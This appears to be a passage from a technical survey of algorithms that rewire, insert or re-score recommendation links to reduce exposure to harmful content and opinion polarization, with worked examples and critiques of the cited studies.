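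Under the strictest constraint, which requires lists to keep 99% of their relevance, many of Gamine's swaps replace one harmful video with another that is equally harmful or worse. The most relevant alternatives to an extreme video are often extreme too, so the algorithm chooses one whose own recommendations lead to less harm later. Someone who watches only one more video may therefore see something worse than before, even though the expected harm over the whole session falls. Fabbri and colleagues' method doesn't allow these swaps, which partly explains why it runs out of possible swaps sooner.

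All these results concern the graph score, the first of the four stages. Testing whether real viewers follow links as the random walk does requires audits and viewing records.

### Why news was harder

Gamine was much less effective on the news articles from January 2021. Coupette and colleagues report a reduction of about 30% at best, after 100 swaps with lists at 95% relevance. Ten swaps achieved roughly the same reduction on the smaller YouTube graph.

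The formula for Δ helps explain the gap. A swap gains much only if both σ and τ are large. A large σ requires an article that many viewers pass through, and few news articles had that much traffic because incoming links were about ten times less concentrated in the news graphs than in the YouTube graphs. A large τ requires a new target with much less exposure than the old one, but reliable and unreliable articles on the same subject linked to each other so often that most articles had similar exposures.

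Keeping recommendations relevant hardly restricted Gamine, because the similarity scores were so close together that replacing an article barely changed a list's nDCG. On the articles about the 6 January Capitol riot, thresholds of 50%, 90% and 95% gave identical results. Gamine's own rule of considering only the 100 most similar articles restricted it more.

It's unclear how much of this applies to news in general. The links in these graphs came from text similarity, but a real news site also recommends popular or recent articles. Those recommendations could create the heavily linked articles that these graphs lacked.

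### How much depends on the labels

Coupette and colleagues scored the YouTube videos in four ways, two with costs of 0 or 1 and two with graded costs. The table gives the costs by channel category for the smaller graph. "Incel" is short for involuntary celibate and MGTOW for Men Going Their Own Way.

| Category | Videos | Narrow | Broad | Graded 1 | Graded 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alt-right | 658 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
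| Alt-lite | 8,908 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Intellectual dark web | 6,720 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Incel and MGTOW | 475 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Men's rights and pick-up artists | 4,581 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| All others | 19,073 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average starting exposure** | | **6.5** | **8.5** | **4.5** | **2.6** |

The last row assumes lists of five, α = 0.05 and equally likely clicks. The same graph with the same simulated viewers looks more than three times as harmful under the broad labels as under the second graded scheme.

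The labels also affect how well rewiring works. Gamine achieved its largest percentage reduction with the narrow labels and its smallest with the second graded scheme. The two graded schemes differ only in whether the intellectual dark web counts as worse or milder than the anti-feminist groups (the fourth and fifth rows).

Fabbri and colleagues' algorithm was far more sensitive and failed completely with the broad labels, which add 5,056 anti-feminist videos. The news graphs show how attempts to lower a maximum can stall. Before rewiring, the longest harmful run was often 19.99 articles, when whole sessions averaged 20, so readers who started from at least one of the articles met almost nothing reliable before leaving. If two unconnected groups of articles share that score, no single swap can lower the maximum. A sum avoids this problem because improving either group lowers it.

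Coupette and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong labels. They swapped the harm scores of randomly chosen harmful and harmless videos, or replaced a score c with 1 − c. Moderate amounts of this noise changed the median video's exposure very little. The largest errors made a few videos look less exposed than they were, so Gamine might miss them. The test used random errors, which tend to cancel out. It doesn't cover the errors that come from labeling videos by channel category, which can affect hundreds of videos at once, always in the same direction.

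### The censorship objection

Someone has to choose these costs, and the choice can be political. Coupette and colleagues acknowledge that steering people away from content, though milder than deleting it, can have "censorship-like effects" if taken to extremes. A platform could use Gamine with biased costs to bury the views of a minority or a political opponent.

They reply that a platform could already do this by changing its recommendation algorithm directly, so Gamine adds no new risk of deliberate abuse. To prevent accidental abuse, they suggest assessing the likely impact and auditing the costs before and during use.

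The first part of this reply is convincing about the platform's power. The mathematics works for any goal. *Efficient Edge Rewiring Strategies for Enhancing PageRank Fairness* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same formula to send more attention to a group, such as women in a male-dominated industry who miss out on job advertisements because of their position in a social network. The algorithm redirects links so that a random walk spends more time on members of the group, and the fast version took a few minutes on a LinkedIn network of more than three million people. A government could use the same method to promote its supporters.

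The second part is harder to accept without more detail. Auditors can check whether a video belongs to its assigned category, but they can't settle whether the intellectual dark web category should have a cost of 1 or 0.2. Rewiring is also less visible than deletion, because creators will notice if a video disappears but may see only a fall in views if it loses a few incoming links.

### Letting users define what they don't want

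One way around this problem is to let each person decide which content they don't want. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to limit the share of recommendations that a user would flag as unwanted. It changes the list that a person receives without changing the links between videos.

De Toni and colleagues used a month of records from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform where users can press "Do not recommend" or "Report". About 29% of the users in the sample had flagged at least one video. Of the 7,601 users they analysed, 60% had flagged fewer than one in a thousand of the videos they saw. The platform didn't always act on this feedback, and it later showed about 8% of these users a video they had already flagged.

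The method is called conformal risk control. A recommender gives every candidate video a score, and the method removes all candidates that score below a threshold λ. To choose λ, it uses records that the recommender did not train on. If R(λ) is the average share of flagged videos in n of these recorded cases, the method picks the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,R(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le t$$

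where t is the largest share of unwanted videos that the user will accept. With 999 cases and a limit of 2%, the measured share has to be 1.9% or less. The small margin allows for the limited amount of data. The limit then holds on average for new cases, whatever recommender the platform uses, provided that new users behave like those in the records and that raising λ never increases the unwanted share.

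Removing videos can leave very little to recommend. Suppose the recommender gives one unwanted video a score of 5 and three acceptable ones a score of 1. Any threshold high enough to remove the unwanted video also removes the other three. De Toni and colleagues therefore fill the gaps with videos that the user has already watched and not flagged. In the Kuaishou data, users flagged only about 0.11% of repeated videos on the second viewing after not flagging them on the first.

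They tested this on 5,657 users and lists of twenty videos. The share of unwanted videos fell by at least the requested amount, and lists with replacements kept a higher nDCG than those with removals alone. Recall, the share of relevant videos that make it into the list, fell under both approaches. The method had to replace or delete every video on the list to remove all unwanted content. The limit failed when the method allowed any previously watched video as a replacement, and held only when the user had watched that video for some time.

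Two models designed to learn from flags needed more replacements than two that ignored them, probably because flags were rare. Because all users share one threshold, those who flag a lot had a disproportionate influence on it. As a result, people who seldom flag may lose more videos than necessary.

This approach uses better evidence of what users dislike than a channel-wide label, but it addresses a different problem. Someone who is becoming interested in extremist videos is unlikely to flag them, and flagged videos on Kuaishou had much the same pattern of watch times as other videos. The guarantee also applies to one list at a time, so an acceptable video may still lead to worse ones. De Toni and colleagues add that showing people the same videos again could increase polarization. Their results come from past records, and no user received the new lists.

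### Re-scoring for people in crisis

RankAid, which Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, designed for people at risk of suicide, treats harm as something that depends on the viewer. A sad film might be harmless to most people but dangerous to someone in crisis. The method takes the relevance score s that an ordinary recommender gives an item and changes it to

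$$\max\,(0,\; s - a\,v\,h + b\,v\,r)$$

Here v is the user's vulnerability, from 0 (stable) to 1 (extreme crisis), h is the item's risk, and r is its potential to comfort. The weights a and b control how strongly the system penalises risk and rewards comfort, but neither has any effect when v is 0.

In the study, *Copycat* has a risk of 0.7 and a comfort score of 0.3, while *Toy Story* has a risk of 0.05 and a comfort score of 0.85. If both weights are 0.2 and the recommender gives the films relevance scores of 0.60 and 0.50, *Copycat* ranks higher for a stable user. For a user in extreme crisis, the score for *Copycat* falls to 0.52 and the score for *Toy Story* rises to 0.66.

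Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues tested RankAid on MovieLens 1M, a standard collection of film ratings. A language model read each film's title, genres and synopsis and gave the film both scores and a label. It labelled 18% of the films harmful and 48% therapeutic. The researchers then raised every user's vulnerability from 0 to 1 in a simulation.

| Vulnerability | Harmful films in the top ten | Therapeutic films in the top ten | nDCG |
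|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | 53.2% | 0.220 |
| 0.56 | 0% | 93.8% | 0.162 |
| 1 | 0% | 97.0% | 0.150 |

nDCG falls by about a third, although they describe the loss of accuracy as slight. Most of that loss has occurred by a vulnerability (v) of 0.56, when the harmful films are gone. Raising v further makes the lists less accurate without removing more harm.

The fall to zero mainly confirms that the formula does what its designers intended, because the same language model's assessments determine both which films RankAid moves down and which films count as harmful in the results. The people in the data were ordinary film fans, because no public dataset combines viewing histories with clinical diagnoses. RankAid also takes each user's vulnerability score as given, whereas a real platform would have to estimate it, for example from posts or searches. A mistake could leave someone in crisis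 unprotected, and collecting the information would raise privacy concerns.

A language model can also re-rank a feed directly, as in Oak, Haroon and colleagues' *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content* (2025). Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation or is hard to inspect, so they use the model only to label films in advance. They also cite Chee and colleagues, who found that fixed penalties on problematic content can fail, or increase harm in the long run, when users' preferences change. RankAid's penalty varies with vulnerability, but the simulation kept each user's taste in films constant.

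## Adding links between opposing groups

The methods described so far depend on labels that mark some content as harmful. Slightly older methods start from two groups that disagree, such as supporters and opponents of gun control, and treat both alike. They add links between the groups and measure success by how soon, or how often, a random walk that starts in one group reaches the other.

### One new link in a six-page graph

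Suppose three red pages and three blue pages form a chain, R1 – R2 – R3 – B1 – B2 – B3, and readers can follow each link in both directions. A reader picks at random among the links on the current page. The crossing time of a red page (mathematicians call it the hitting time) is the expected number of clicks before the reader reaches any blue page. It equals one click plus the average crossing time of the neighbouring pages, with blue pages counting as zero:

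$$H_{R1} = 1 + H_{R2}, \qquad H_{R2} = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}H_{R1} + \tfrac{1}{2}H_{R3}, \qquad H_{R3} = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}H_{R2}$$

The solution is 9, 8 and 5 clicks. R1 is only three links from the nearest blue page, but readers keep turning back. The table shows the effect of adding one link from a red page to a blue page it doesn't already link to.

| Source of the new link | R1 | R2 | R3 | Average |
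|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new link | 9 | 8 | 5 | 7.33 |
| R1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.33 |
| R2 | 4.33 | 3.33 | 2.67 | 3.44 |
| R3 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 5.33 |

The link can lead to any blue page with the same result, because the count stops there. The best page to link from in this example is the most remote one. In a larger graph, a remote page may have few visitors, so the published algorithms look for pages or people that many walks pass through.

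### Random-walk controversy

Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2016) applied this idea to Twitter in *Reducing Controversy by Connecting Opposing Views*. In their graph, each node is a person who tweeted about a topic, and an arrow runs from each person to anyone they retweeted. They treat a retweet as an endorsement. A graph-partitioning program splits the people into two sides, X and Y, based only on who retweeted whom.

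To measure the division, they use the random-walk controversy score, or RWC, which the same four researchers had introduced in *Quantifying Controversy in Social Media* (2015). A walk follows the arrows, but at every step it has a fixed chance of jumping back to a random person on its home side. The most retweeted people on each side are its hubs. If a_XY is the share of time that a walk based in X spends at the hubs of Y, then

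$$\mathrm{RWC} = (a_{XX} + a_{YY}) - (a_{XY} + a_{YX})$$

The score is high when walks mostly visit the hubs of their own side.

Garimella and colleagues worked out the best single link for a simple case in which each side is a star, with one hub and a very large number of followers who retweet only that hub. If the chance of jumping home is 15%, their formulas give an RWC of 0.92 before any change. A link from one hub to the other lowers it to 0.51, and a link from a hub to an ordinary member of the other side lowers it to 0.53. A link from an ordinary follower leaves it at 0.92, because hardly any walks pass through one follower. The example exaggerates the benefit of linking hubs because these hubs retweet nobody else, so every walk that continues from the hub must take the new link.

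Their algorithm, ROV (for "recommend opposing view"), considers only links between hubs. It calculates how much each possible link, in each direction, would lower RWC on its own, and returns the k links that would lower it most. Unlike a true greedy method, it doesn't consider every pair of people or recompute the score after adding each link, so it may choose several links whose effects largely overlap.

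A platform can't create these links itself, because a link appears only when someone retweets. On the topic of Obamacare, ROV's suggestions included a link from Mitt Romney to Barack Obama, which would have required Romney to endorse his opponent. A second version, ROV-AP, therefore multiplies each link's effect by its estimated chance of acceptance. A link that would lower RWC by 0.05 but has a 1% chance of acceptance scores 0.0005, half as much as one that would lower it by 0.01 and has a 10% chance.

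To estimate these chances, Garimella and colleagues gave each person a polarity between −1 and 1, based on how quickly random walks from that person reach each side's hubs. They sorted people into ten bands of polarity and, for each pair of bands, calculated the share of tweets seen that were retweeted. These estimates typically ranked a real link above a missing one 79% of the time, compared with 60% to 71% for five standard methods of predicting links. However, this test covers only unprompted retweets, so an experiment is needed to show whether people accept a suggested link to the other side.

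ROV-AP's suggestions were more plausible. One linked a gun-control organisation to a conservative radio host. The median number of followers fell from 50,729 to 36,160, and the two accounts in a suggested pair had more retweeters in common.

The tests used ten Twitter topics, with 1,610 to 9,434 people and 1,978 to 14,476 links each. In the main comparison, the researchers added 2% more links, or roughly 40 to 290 per topic. ROV lowered RWC nearly as much as the exhaustive greedy method, and ROV-AP came next. Three methods designed to make networks more cohesive in general did worse. Garimella and colleagues plot the reductions as curves without stating percentages, and calculate them as if every suggested link were accepted.

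RWC has since been criticized, partly by its creators, two of whom co-wrote *DSP* (Preti, Riondato and colleagues, 2025). *DSP* shows that RWC is positive even on random networks, where the division into two sides is meaningless. The bias arises because a walk that starts at a hub has already "reached" a hub on its own side. It is negligible with ten hubs among thousands of people, but can be large in small networks or with more hubs. *DSP* also cites evidence that the scores of real networks often persist when their links are randomly reshuffled, as long as each person keeps the same number of links. When an algorithm lowers RWC, part of the drop may therefore not reflect a reduction in division.

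The replacement score, DSP, uses no hubs and lets information start from anyone. It compares how much of the information reaching people comes from their own side with how much comes from the other side. Its expected value on random networks is zero.

### Bubble radius

Haddadan, Menghini and colleagues (2021), in *RePBubLik*, turned from people to pages, where an editor can add links directly. Their bubble radius is the crossing time with a cap:

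$$B(v) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min(t,\, T_v)\right]$$

Here T_v is the number of clicks a reader who starts at page v needs to reach a page with the opposite opinion, and t is the most clicks a reader will make. With t = 10, a page with no route to the other side has a radius of 10. Capping the clicks at t prevents the unrealistic runs of hundreds of videos that the segregation score produces.

Pages with a radius of at least t/2 are "parochial", and the structural bias of the graph is the sum of their radii. Finding the fewest links that would leave no parochial pages is NP-hard, and hard even to approximate well. Haddadan and colleagues therefore look for the k links that would most reduce the average radius of the initially parochial pages.

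As in the six-page chain, the target doesn't matter, so the algorithm only has to choose sources. It scores a page v by multiplying the chance that readers would follow a new link there by the page's closeness to the set S of parochial pages on the same side:

$$r(v) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{w \in S}\left(t' - \mathbb{E}\left[\min(t',\, T_{w \to v})\right]\right), \qquad t' = t - 2$$

A page has high closeness if readers who start at many other parochial pages soon reach it. RePBubLik adds a link from the highest-scoring page to any page on the other side, recomputes everything and repeats.

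The reduction has diminishing returns, so this method comes with a guarantee. Let γ be the largest expected number of times that a reader visits the starting page before crossing over or reaching the cap, including the first visit. RePBubLik then achieves at least

$$\frac{1}{(4\gamma + 1)(1 + 1/e)}$$

of the best possible reduction. Since γ is at least 1, the formula never promises more than about 15%. If readers often return to where they began and γ is 2, it promises about 8%.

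The experiments use a faster version, RePBubLik+, which has no guarantee. It computes closeness only once and divides a page's score by one plus the number of new links the page already has. This penalty spreads the links over more pages.

Haddadan and colleagues tested the method on four Wikipedia topics, three pairs of Amazon book categories and a network of US political blogs. The graphs had between 260 and about 20,500 nodes. For Wikipedia, the probability of following each link came from records of what readers clicked, which is better evidence than a guess based on position in a list. They added up to 400 links to most graphs and up to 2,000 to the two largest Wikipedia graphs. The number of parochial pages often fell to zero. Before the links were added, parochial pages made up 86% of the pages on one side of the abortion topic and 89% on the other.

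However, 400 links is a large addition, equal to 21% of the links already in the abortion graph and 55% of those in the guns graph. By that point, choosing sources at random from the parochial pages worked just as well as RePBubLik+, which was mainly better for the first few links. On the political blogs, RePBubLik+ did worse than choosing at random among the most central pages. The Amazon results are also weak evidence about polarisation, since the "opposing" groups are categories such as mathematics and astronomy.

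ROV improved the bubble radius at first, but the gains soon levelled off because it kept attaching links to the same few hubs. Node2vec, an ordinary method for recommending links between similar nodes, barely reduced the structural bias and increased it on some graphs.

### Minimising the crossing time directly

RePBubLik's guarantee applies to the reduction in the radius, so, as with Gamine, the remaining radius can be much larger than it would be with the best set of links. Adriaens, Wang and Gionis (2023), in *Minimizing Hitting Time between Disparate Groups with Shortcut Edges*, seek guarantees for the crossing time that remains. They use two-way links and no cap, as in the six-page chain.

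For the average crossing time, they prove that a greedy algorithm can get within a factor of 1 + ε of the best result for k links, but it may have to add as many as k ln(n³/ε) links, where n is the number of nodes. In their version of the Wikipedia guns graph, which has 251 pages and 550 links, getting within 10% of the best result for ten links could mean adding 189.

The longest crossing time is harder to reduce. In a chain of five pages with a blue page in the middle and two red pages on each side, a reader at either end needs four clicks on average to reach the blue page. Linking one end to the blue page leaves the longest time at four, because the other end hasn't changed. Linking both ends lowers it to two. Neither link alone reduces the longest time, so a greedy algorithm has no basis for choosing either, the same obstacle that stalled Fabbri and colleagues' algorithm.

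Adriaens and colleagues argue that Fabbri and colleagues' proof that no guarantee is possible depends on combining a maximum with a guarantee about the *reduction*. When they minimise the longest crossing time itself, they obtain guarantees, but these are weak. In one, the error factor can grow in proportion to n^(3/4).

The new objective made very little difference in practice. Adriaens and colleagues ran a fast version of their algorithm on five of the Wikipedia and Amazon topics, with 88 to 3,236 nodes, and set the number of new links as a share of the red nodes. This version lowered both the average and the longest crossing time about as much as RePBubLik+ did, and both methods beat ROV. This is expected, because the link that reduces the average most also leaves the lowest average. The experiments stopped after k links, so the guarantee that requires extra links doesn't apply to them.

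The results for all three methods come from computations on recorded graphs, and no reader or Twitter user saw the new links. The evidence therefore covers only the first of the four stages, a lower graph score.

### When one side is harmful

Two-way insertion makes sense if both sides deserve a hearing, but it can backfire if one side is harmful. Suppose the blue pages in the six-page chain are harmful and the red ones neutral. If an editor links R1 and B3 in both directions, the chain becomes a ring. The average number of clicks it takes readers to get from a harmful page to a neutral one then falls from 7.33 to 3.33, but so does the average from a neutral page to a harmful one.

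Total exposure doesn't change. With a stopping probability of 0.1, six sessions, one starting from each page, include 60 page views in total. The two sides mirror each other before and after the change, so 30 of those views are harmful both times. If the editor adds only the link from B3 to R1, readers leave the harmful side just as quickly, but harmful views fall from 30 to 21.8.

Fabbri and colleagues allow changes only from harmful to neutral content. ROV's candidate links run in both directions. RePBubLik chooses links for each side separately, so an editor could run it for the harmful side alone, although the published experiments divide the links between both sides. Adriaens and colleagues count only the time it takes to get from red to blue, but their links are two-way, so a platform that labelled harmful content red and used their method would also create new routes into that content.

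### Lists without a spare slot

Adding a link lengthens the list of suggestions, which is a problem for "watch next" lists. Suppose a viewer is equally likely to click any of five suggestions, four of them harmful. Adding a neutral sixth suggestion lowers the chance of a harmful click from 80% to 67%. Replacing a harmful suggestion with the neutral one lowers it to 60% and keeps the list at five.

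If the app can show only five recommendations, adding one becomes rewiring because it replaces another, so the platform must check that the new list is still relevant. None of the three insertion methods has a relevance constraint, though ROV-AP's estimate of how likely users are to accept a link serves a similar purpose.

When Fabbri and colleagues adapted RePBubLik to swap links, it did worse than their own algorithm. Coupette and colleagues give this as one reason for leaving insertion methods out of their tests. That is fair for video lists, but the comparison is little evidence of how insertion methods perform on pages that have room for more links.

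### Whether crossing over is the right goal

All these methods count a walk as a success if it reaches the other side, whatever the person finds there. But Garimella and colleagues cite a study in which people still preferred material that supported their existing attitudes when opposing views appeared beside it. In another study they cite, simply displaying opposing views had a negative emotional effect. Crossing times don't measure these reactions, which is one reason other researchers model how opinions change after links are added.

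Much of the later work still aims to get random walks to cross between groups. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* lists several variants of RWC, including one that penalises long runs within a single community. It also describes the opposite approach of deleting links that keep walks on one side.

Gehlot, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Minimizing Perception Gap in Social Networks*, propose a different goal, which is that people's contacts should be representative of the whole network. Each person i has an opinion between −1 and 1. If m_i is the average opinion among that person and their contacts, and m is the average of the whole network, the perception gap is

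$$\sum_i (m_i - m)^2$$

By this measure, a link between opposing groups can do harm. Suppose eight people in a network of ten hold the opinion 1 and two hold −1, so the average is 0.6. One person's circle, which includes that person, has four people at 1 and one at −1. Its average is also 0.6, so this person adds nothing to the gap. A new link to the other person at −1 lowers the circle's average to 0.33 and raises this person's contribution to 0.07.

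New links can widen the gap as well as narrow it, which makes the problem hard to solve with any guarantee. Gehlot and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can keep the remaining gap within any bounded factor of the smallest possible. But simple greedy methods came close to the best solution on real network data, including data from Reddit and Twitter. A small gap isn't always desirable. For example, if most people in a network believe a false rumour, the gap is smallest when everyone's contacts believe it in the same proportion.

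## Predicting opinions after links are added

Opinion models predict how users' opinions change after links are added, which random walks between opposing sides don't measure. The models give every user in a social graph an opinion and a rule for responding to contacts, then calculate where opinions settle before and after a link is added. The best-known results on link recommendation use the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which assumes that contact always draws people's opinions closer together.

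### Inner and expressed opinions

Each user has two opinions on a single issue, both numbers from −1 to 1. The inner opinion s never changes and represents what the person would think without any outside influence. The expressed opinion z is what others hear. In every round, each user's new expressed opinion is the average of that user's inner opinion and the contacts' latest expressed opinions:

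$$z_i \leftarrow \frac{s_i + \sum_j w_{ij} z_j}{1 + \sum_j w_{ij}}$$

The weight w_ij is 1 for an ordinary link and higher for people who interact more. All links are two-way.

Suppose Ana's inner opinion is +1 and Ben's is −1. Without a link, they express those opinions. With a link, each repeatedly averages their own inner opinion with the opinion the other last expressed. In the first round, both get 0. In the next, Ana averages +1 with 0 and gets 0.5, while Ben gets −0.5. Ana's opinion then goes to 0.25, 0.375 and so on, until the two settle at +1/3 and −1/3.

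There is no need to work through the rounds, because the settled opinions solve a set of linear equations:

$$z = (I + L)^{-1} s$$

L is the graph Laplacian, a table with each user's total link weight on the diagonal and −w_ij everywhere else. For Ana and Ben,

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I+L)^{-1} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

so Ana's expressed opinion is two thirds Ana's inner opinion and one third Ben's.

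Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fast Computation and Optimization for Opinion-Based Quantities of Friedkin-Johnsen Model* that this matrix also describes a random walk. At a user with d contacts, the walk stops with probability 1/(1 + d) and otherwise moves to a random contact. A user's expressed opinion is the average inner opinion of the people at whom walks from that user stop.

### Polarization, disagreement and their sum

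Polarization measures how far expressed opinions are from their average, and disagreement measures how far apart linked people are:

$$\mathrm{Pol} = \sum_i (z_i - \mathrm{mean}(z))^2, \qquad \mathrm{Dis} = \sum_{\text{links } ij} w_{ij}(z_i - z_j)^2$$

Musco, Musco and Tsourakakis (2017), in *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks*, proposed adding the two together to form the polarization-disagreement index. If s̄ is the list of inner opinions after subtracting their average, the sum simplifies to

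$$\mathrm{Pol} + \mathrm{Dis} = \bar{s}^{T}(I+L)^{-1}\bar{s}$$

Without a link, Ana and Ben have a polarization of 2 and a disagreement of 0, for a sum of 2. With the link, polarization is 2/9 and disagreement is 4/9, for a sum of 2/3. Disagreement rises because, without the link, neither had a contact to disagree with.

Polarization in this sense is about positions on one issue and doesn't cover affective polarization.

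### Why a new link can't raise the sum

The proof uses a third quantity, internal conflict, which is the sum of the squared gaps between what people think and what they express. Chitra and Musco (2019), in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, set out two facts about it. The settled opinions are the ones that make disagreement plus internal conflict as small as possible, and at that point

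$$\mathrm{Pol} + 2\,\mathrm{Dis} + \mathrm{Conflict} = \bar{s}^{T}\bar{s}$$

The right-hand side depends only on inner opinions, so links can't change it. Polarization plus disagreement therefore equals this fixed total minus the minimum of disagreement plus conflict. A new link adds a nonnegative term to disagreement, whatever opinions people express, so this minimum can't fall and polarization plus disagreement can't rise.

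Zhu, Bao and Zhang (2021), in *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks via Link Recommendation*, give the exact reduction from linking users u and v:

$$\frac{(z_u - z_v)^2}{1 + r_{uv}}$$

Here r_uv is a distance between 0 and 2 that depends only on the existing links. Ana's and Ben's opinions start 2 apart and r = 2, so linking them reduces the sum by 4/3, from 2 to 2/3.

Polarization by itself can still rise. Suppose Ana and Ben are already linked, and Chloe, who has no contacts, has an inner opinion of +0.2. The table shows what happens if a platform links Ana and Chloe.

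| Links | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Polarization | Disagreement | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana–Ben | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.20 | 0.249 | 0.444 | 0.693 |
| Ana–Ben and Ana–Chloe | 0.30 | −0.35 | 0.25 | 0.262 | 0.425 | 0.687 |

Chloe moves towards Ana and away from the average of 0.07. Ana becomes slightly less positive and pulls Ben less, so Ben moves back towards −1.

This matters for ordinary link recommenders, which mostly suggest people with a lot in common. In *On the Relationship Between Relevance and Conflict in Online Social Link Recommendations*, Wang and Kleinberg (2023) ask how closely the links that platforms recommend for relevance match the ones that would most reduce the sum. The formula gives part of the answer, since it shows that a link between people who already express nearly the same opinion barely lowers the sum but can't raise it. A recommender that only adds links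 can therefore miss chances to lower the sum without ever raising it, though it may raise polarization if many of its suggestions resemble the link between Ana and Chloe.

### Designing a whole network

Musco and colleagues looked for the network with the lowest index when links can be placed freely but their total weight is fixed. This problem is convex, so any solution that small changes can't improve is the best one overall, and a computer can find it by repeated small improvements. Convexity depends on giving polarization and disagreement equal weight. They prove that disagreement alone is not convex, and report counterexamples for other weightings.

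They also prove that a network of n users can get within a factor of about 1 + ε of the lowest index with only a number of links proportional to n/ε². For a Reddit network of 556 users and 8,969 links, the best design spread its weight over 103,050 links, but a thinned version with 7,521 did almost as well. The best designs looked close to random, with no clear division into two camps.

Musco and colleagues report that redesigning the Reddit network lowered the index about 60,000-fold, from 138.02 to 0.0022. On a Twitter network of 548 users, it fell from 199.84 to 30.11. The starting values conflict with the paper's definitions. Opinions run from 0 to 1, so the index for 548 users can't exceed 548/4, or 137. On Reddit, a fixed total weight of 8,969 limits any reduction to a factor of 17,939 (one plus twice the weight). The starting values probably include the average opinion, which the definition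 subtracts. Without that subtraction, 556 users who all held an opinion of 0.5 would have an index of 139 instead of 0. The true improvement is probably far smaller than 60,000-fold.

In *Towards Consensus*, Rácz and Rigobon (2022) study polarization separately from disagreement and let a planner make a limited number of changes to an existing network. They prove that polarization is lowest when everyone is linked to everyone else, although adding an individual link can raise it. They also tested four rules of thumb for choosing changes, and in several networks a few changes reduced polarization a lot. One rule uses the Fiedler vector, which gives each user a number based only on the network's links. Users with numbers at opposite extremes tend to be on opposite sides of a bottleneck. In networks without strong communities, this rule lowered polarization without lowering homophily, but it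 did significantly worse than the other rules in several networks. Rácz and Rigobon could not determine which properties of a network limit what a planner can achieve.

### Choosing a few links to add

A platform can't redraw everyone's friendships, so Zhu and colleagues use a greedy algorithm to choose k links to add from a list of candidates. Adding links doesn't always have diminishing returns, so the usual guarantee of at least 63% of the best possible reduction doesn't apply. They prove a weaker guarantee that depends on how evenly connected the network is. If the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Laplacian is 0.1, which indicates a narrow bottleneck, and the largest is 50 once all the candidate links are in place, the guarantee is only about 0.05%.

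The algorithm did much better than that in practice. On four networks with 34 to 516 nodes, Zhu and colleagues added up to eight links from 30 candidates, and the greedy choices were almost as good as the best set. A faster version achieved about 99% of the greedy reduction on larger networks and took just under two hours on a YouTube network of 1.1 million users. These tests are weak evidence of how much new links would change real opinions, because Zhu and colleagues drew the opinions at random from standard distributions and some of the networks, such as the US power grid, weren't social.

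In the formula, 1 + r_uv is always between 1 and 3, so the gap in opinions usually decides how the algorithm ranks links. The links it ranks highest join people who disagree strongly, and these are often the links people are least likely to accept. Garimella and colleagues' ROV-AP reduces the value of such suggestions, but Zhu and colleagues count every suggested link as if both people had accepted it.

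Sun and colleagues made the calculations even faster by using the random-walk description of the model. Their method samples some users and starts a walk from each. If a walk reaches someone an earlier walk visited, it ends there and uses the earlier walk's result. The number of sampled users and repetitions depends on the accuracy required, not the network's size, so the method can estimate polarization and disagreement without visiting everyone. They use the same sampling to choose links. This lets researchers apply the model to very large networks, but it doesn't make the model's assumptions more realistic.

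### How lowering disagreement can raise polarization

The review *Evaluation and Control of Opinion Polarization and Disagreement* (2021) notes that researchers often assume platforms want to reduce disagreement for commercial reasons, because people may engage more with content they agree with. Chitra and Musco modelled a platform with this goal that shows people more from some contacts and less from others, while keeping each person's total contact the same. Some link weights therefore fall, so the proof about adding links no longer applies.

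Suppose two people with an inner opinion of +1 and two with −1 form a ring, arranged so that each has one like-minded contact and one opponent. All links start with a weight of 1. The platform then shifts weight from the links between opponents to the links between like-minded people.

| Weight of each link between opponents | Expressed opinions | Polarization | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.33 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
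| 0.5 | ±0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | ±0.83 | 2.78 | 0.56 |
| 0 | ±1 | 4.00 | 0 |

When the platform halves the weight of links between opponents, disagreement at first falls from 0.89 to 0.44. But people then hear less from the other side, so their opinions move apart and disagreement rises to 1.00. Polarization more than doubles, and the platform misses its target. It can reach the target only by cutting the weight much further, which makes polarization several times higher.

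Chitra and Musco found both effects in networks of the same size as those of Musco and colleagues, taken from the same data. They alternated between letting opinions settle and letting the platform adjust the weights. They measured the size of the adjustment as the square root of the summed squared changes in weight, divided by the square root of the summed squared original weights. With this size limited to 0.5, the size of the first adjustment in the ring, polarization rose about 700-fold on Reddit and 60-fold on Twitter. On Reddit, disagreement also rose at limits below 0.7.

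They explain the size of these increases by what they call "fragile consensus". If two equal groups hold inner opinions of +1 and −1, and each person has on average c contacts in the other group, polarization per person is roughly

$$\frac{1}{(1+2c)^2}$$

The formula gives 0.002 when each person has ten contacts in the other group and 0.11, about 49 times as much, when each has one. Contacts within a person's own group don't affect the result. The formula is exact for an averaged network. For large random networks, Chitra and Musco prove that it is accurate to within a constant factor with high probability, if people have enough contacts in both groups.

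The increases are large partly because the starting values were tiny. Polarization can't exceed the number of users, so a 700-fold rise among 556 Reddit users means it began below 0.8. At that level, the typical user's opinion was within 0.04 of the average on a scale from −1 to 1. People posting in a politics forum are unlikely to have agreed so closely. Chitra and Musco estimated each user's opinion by averaging the sentiment of several posts, which may have hidden most of the real differences.

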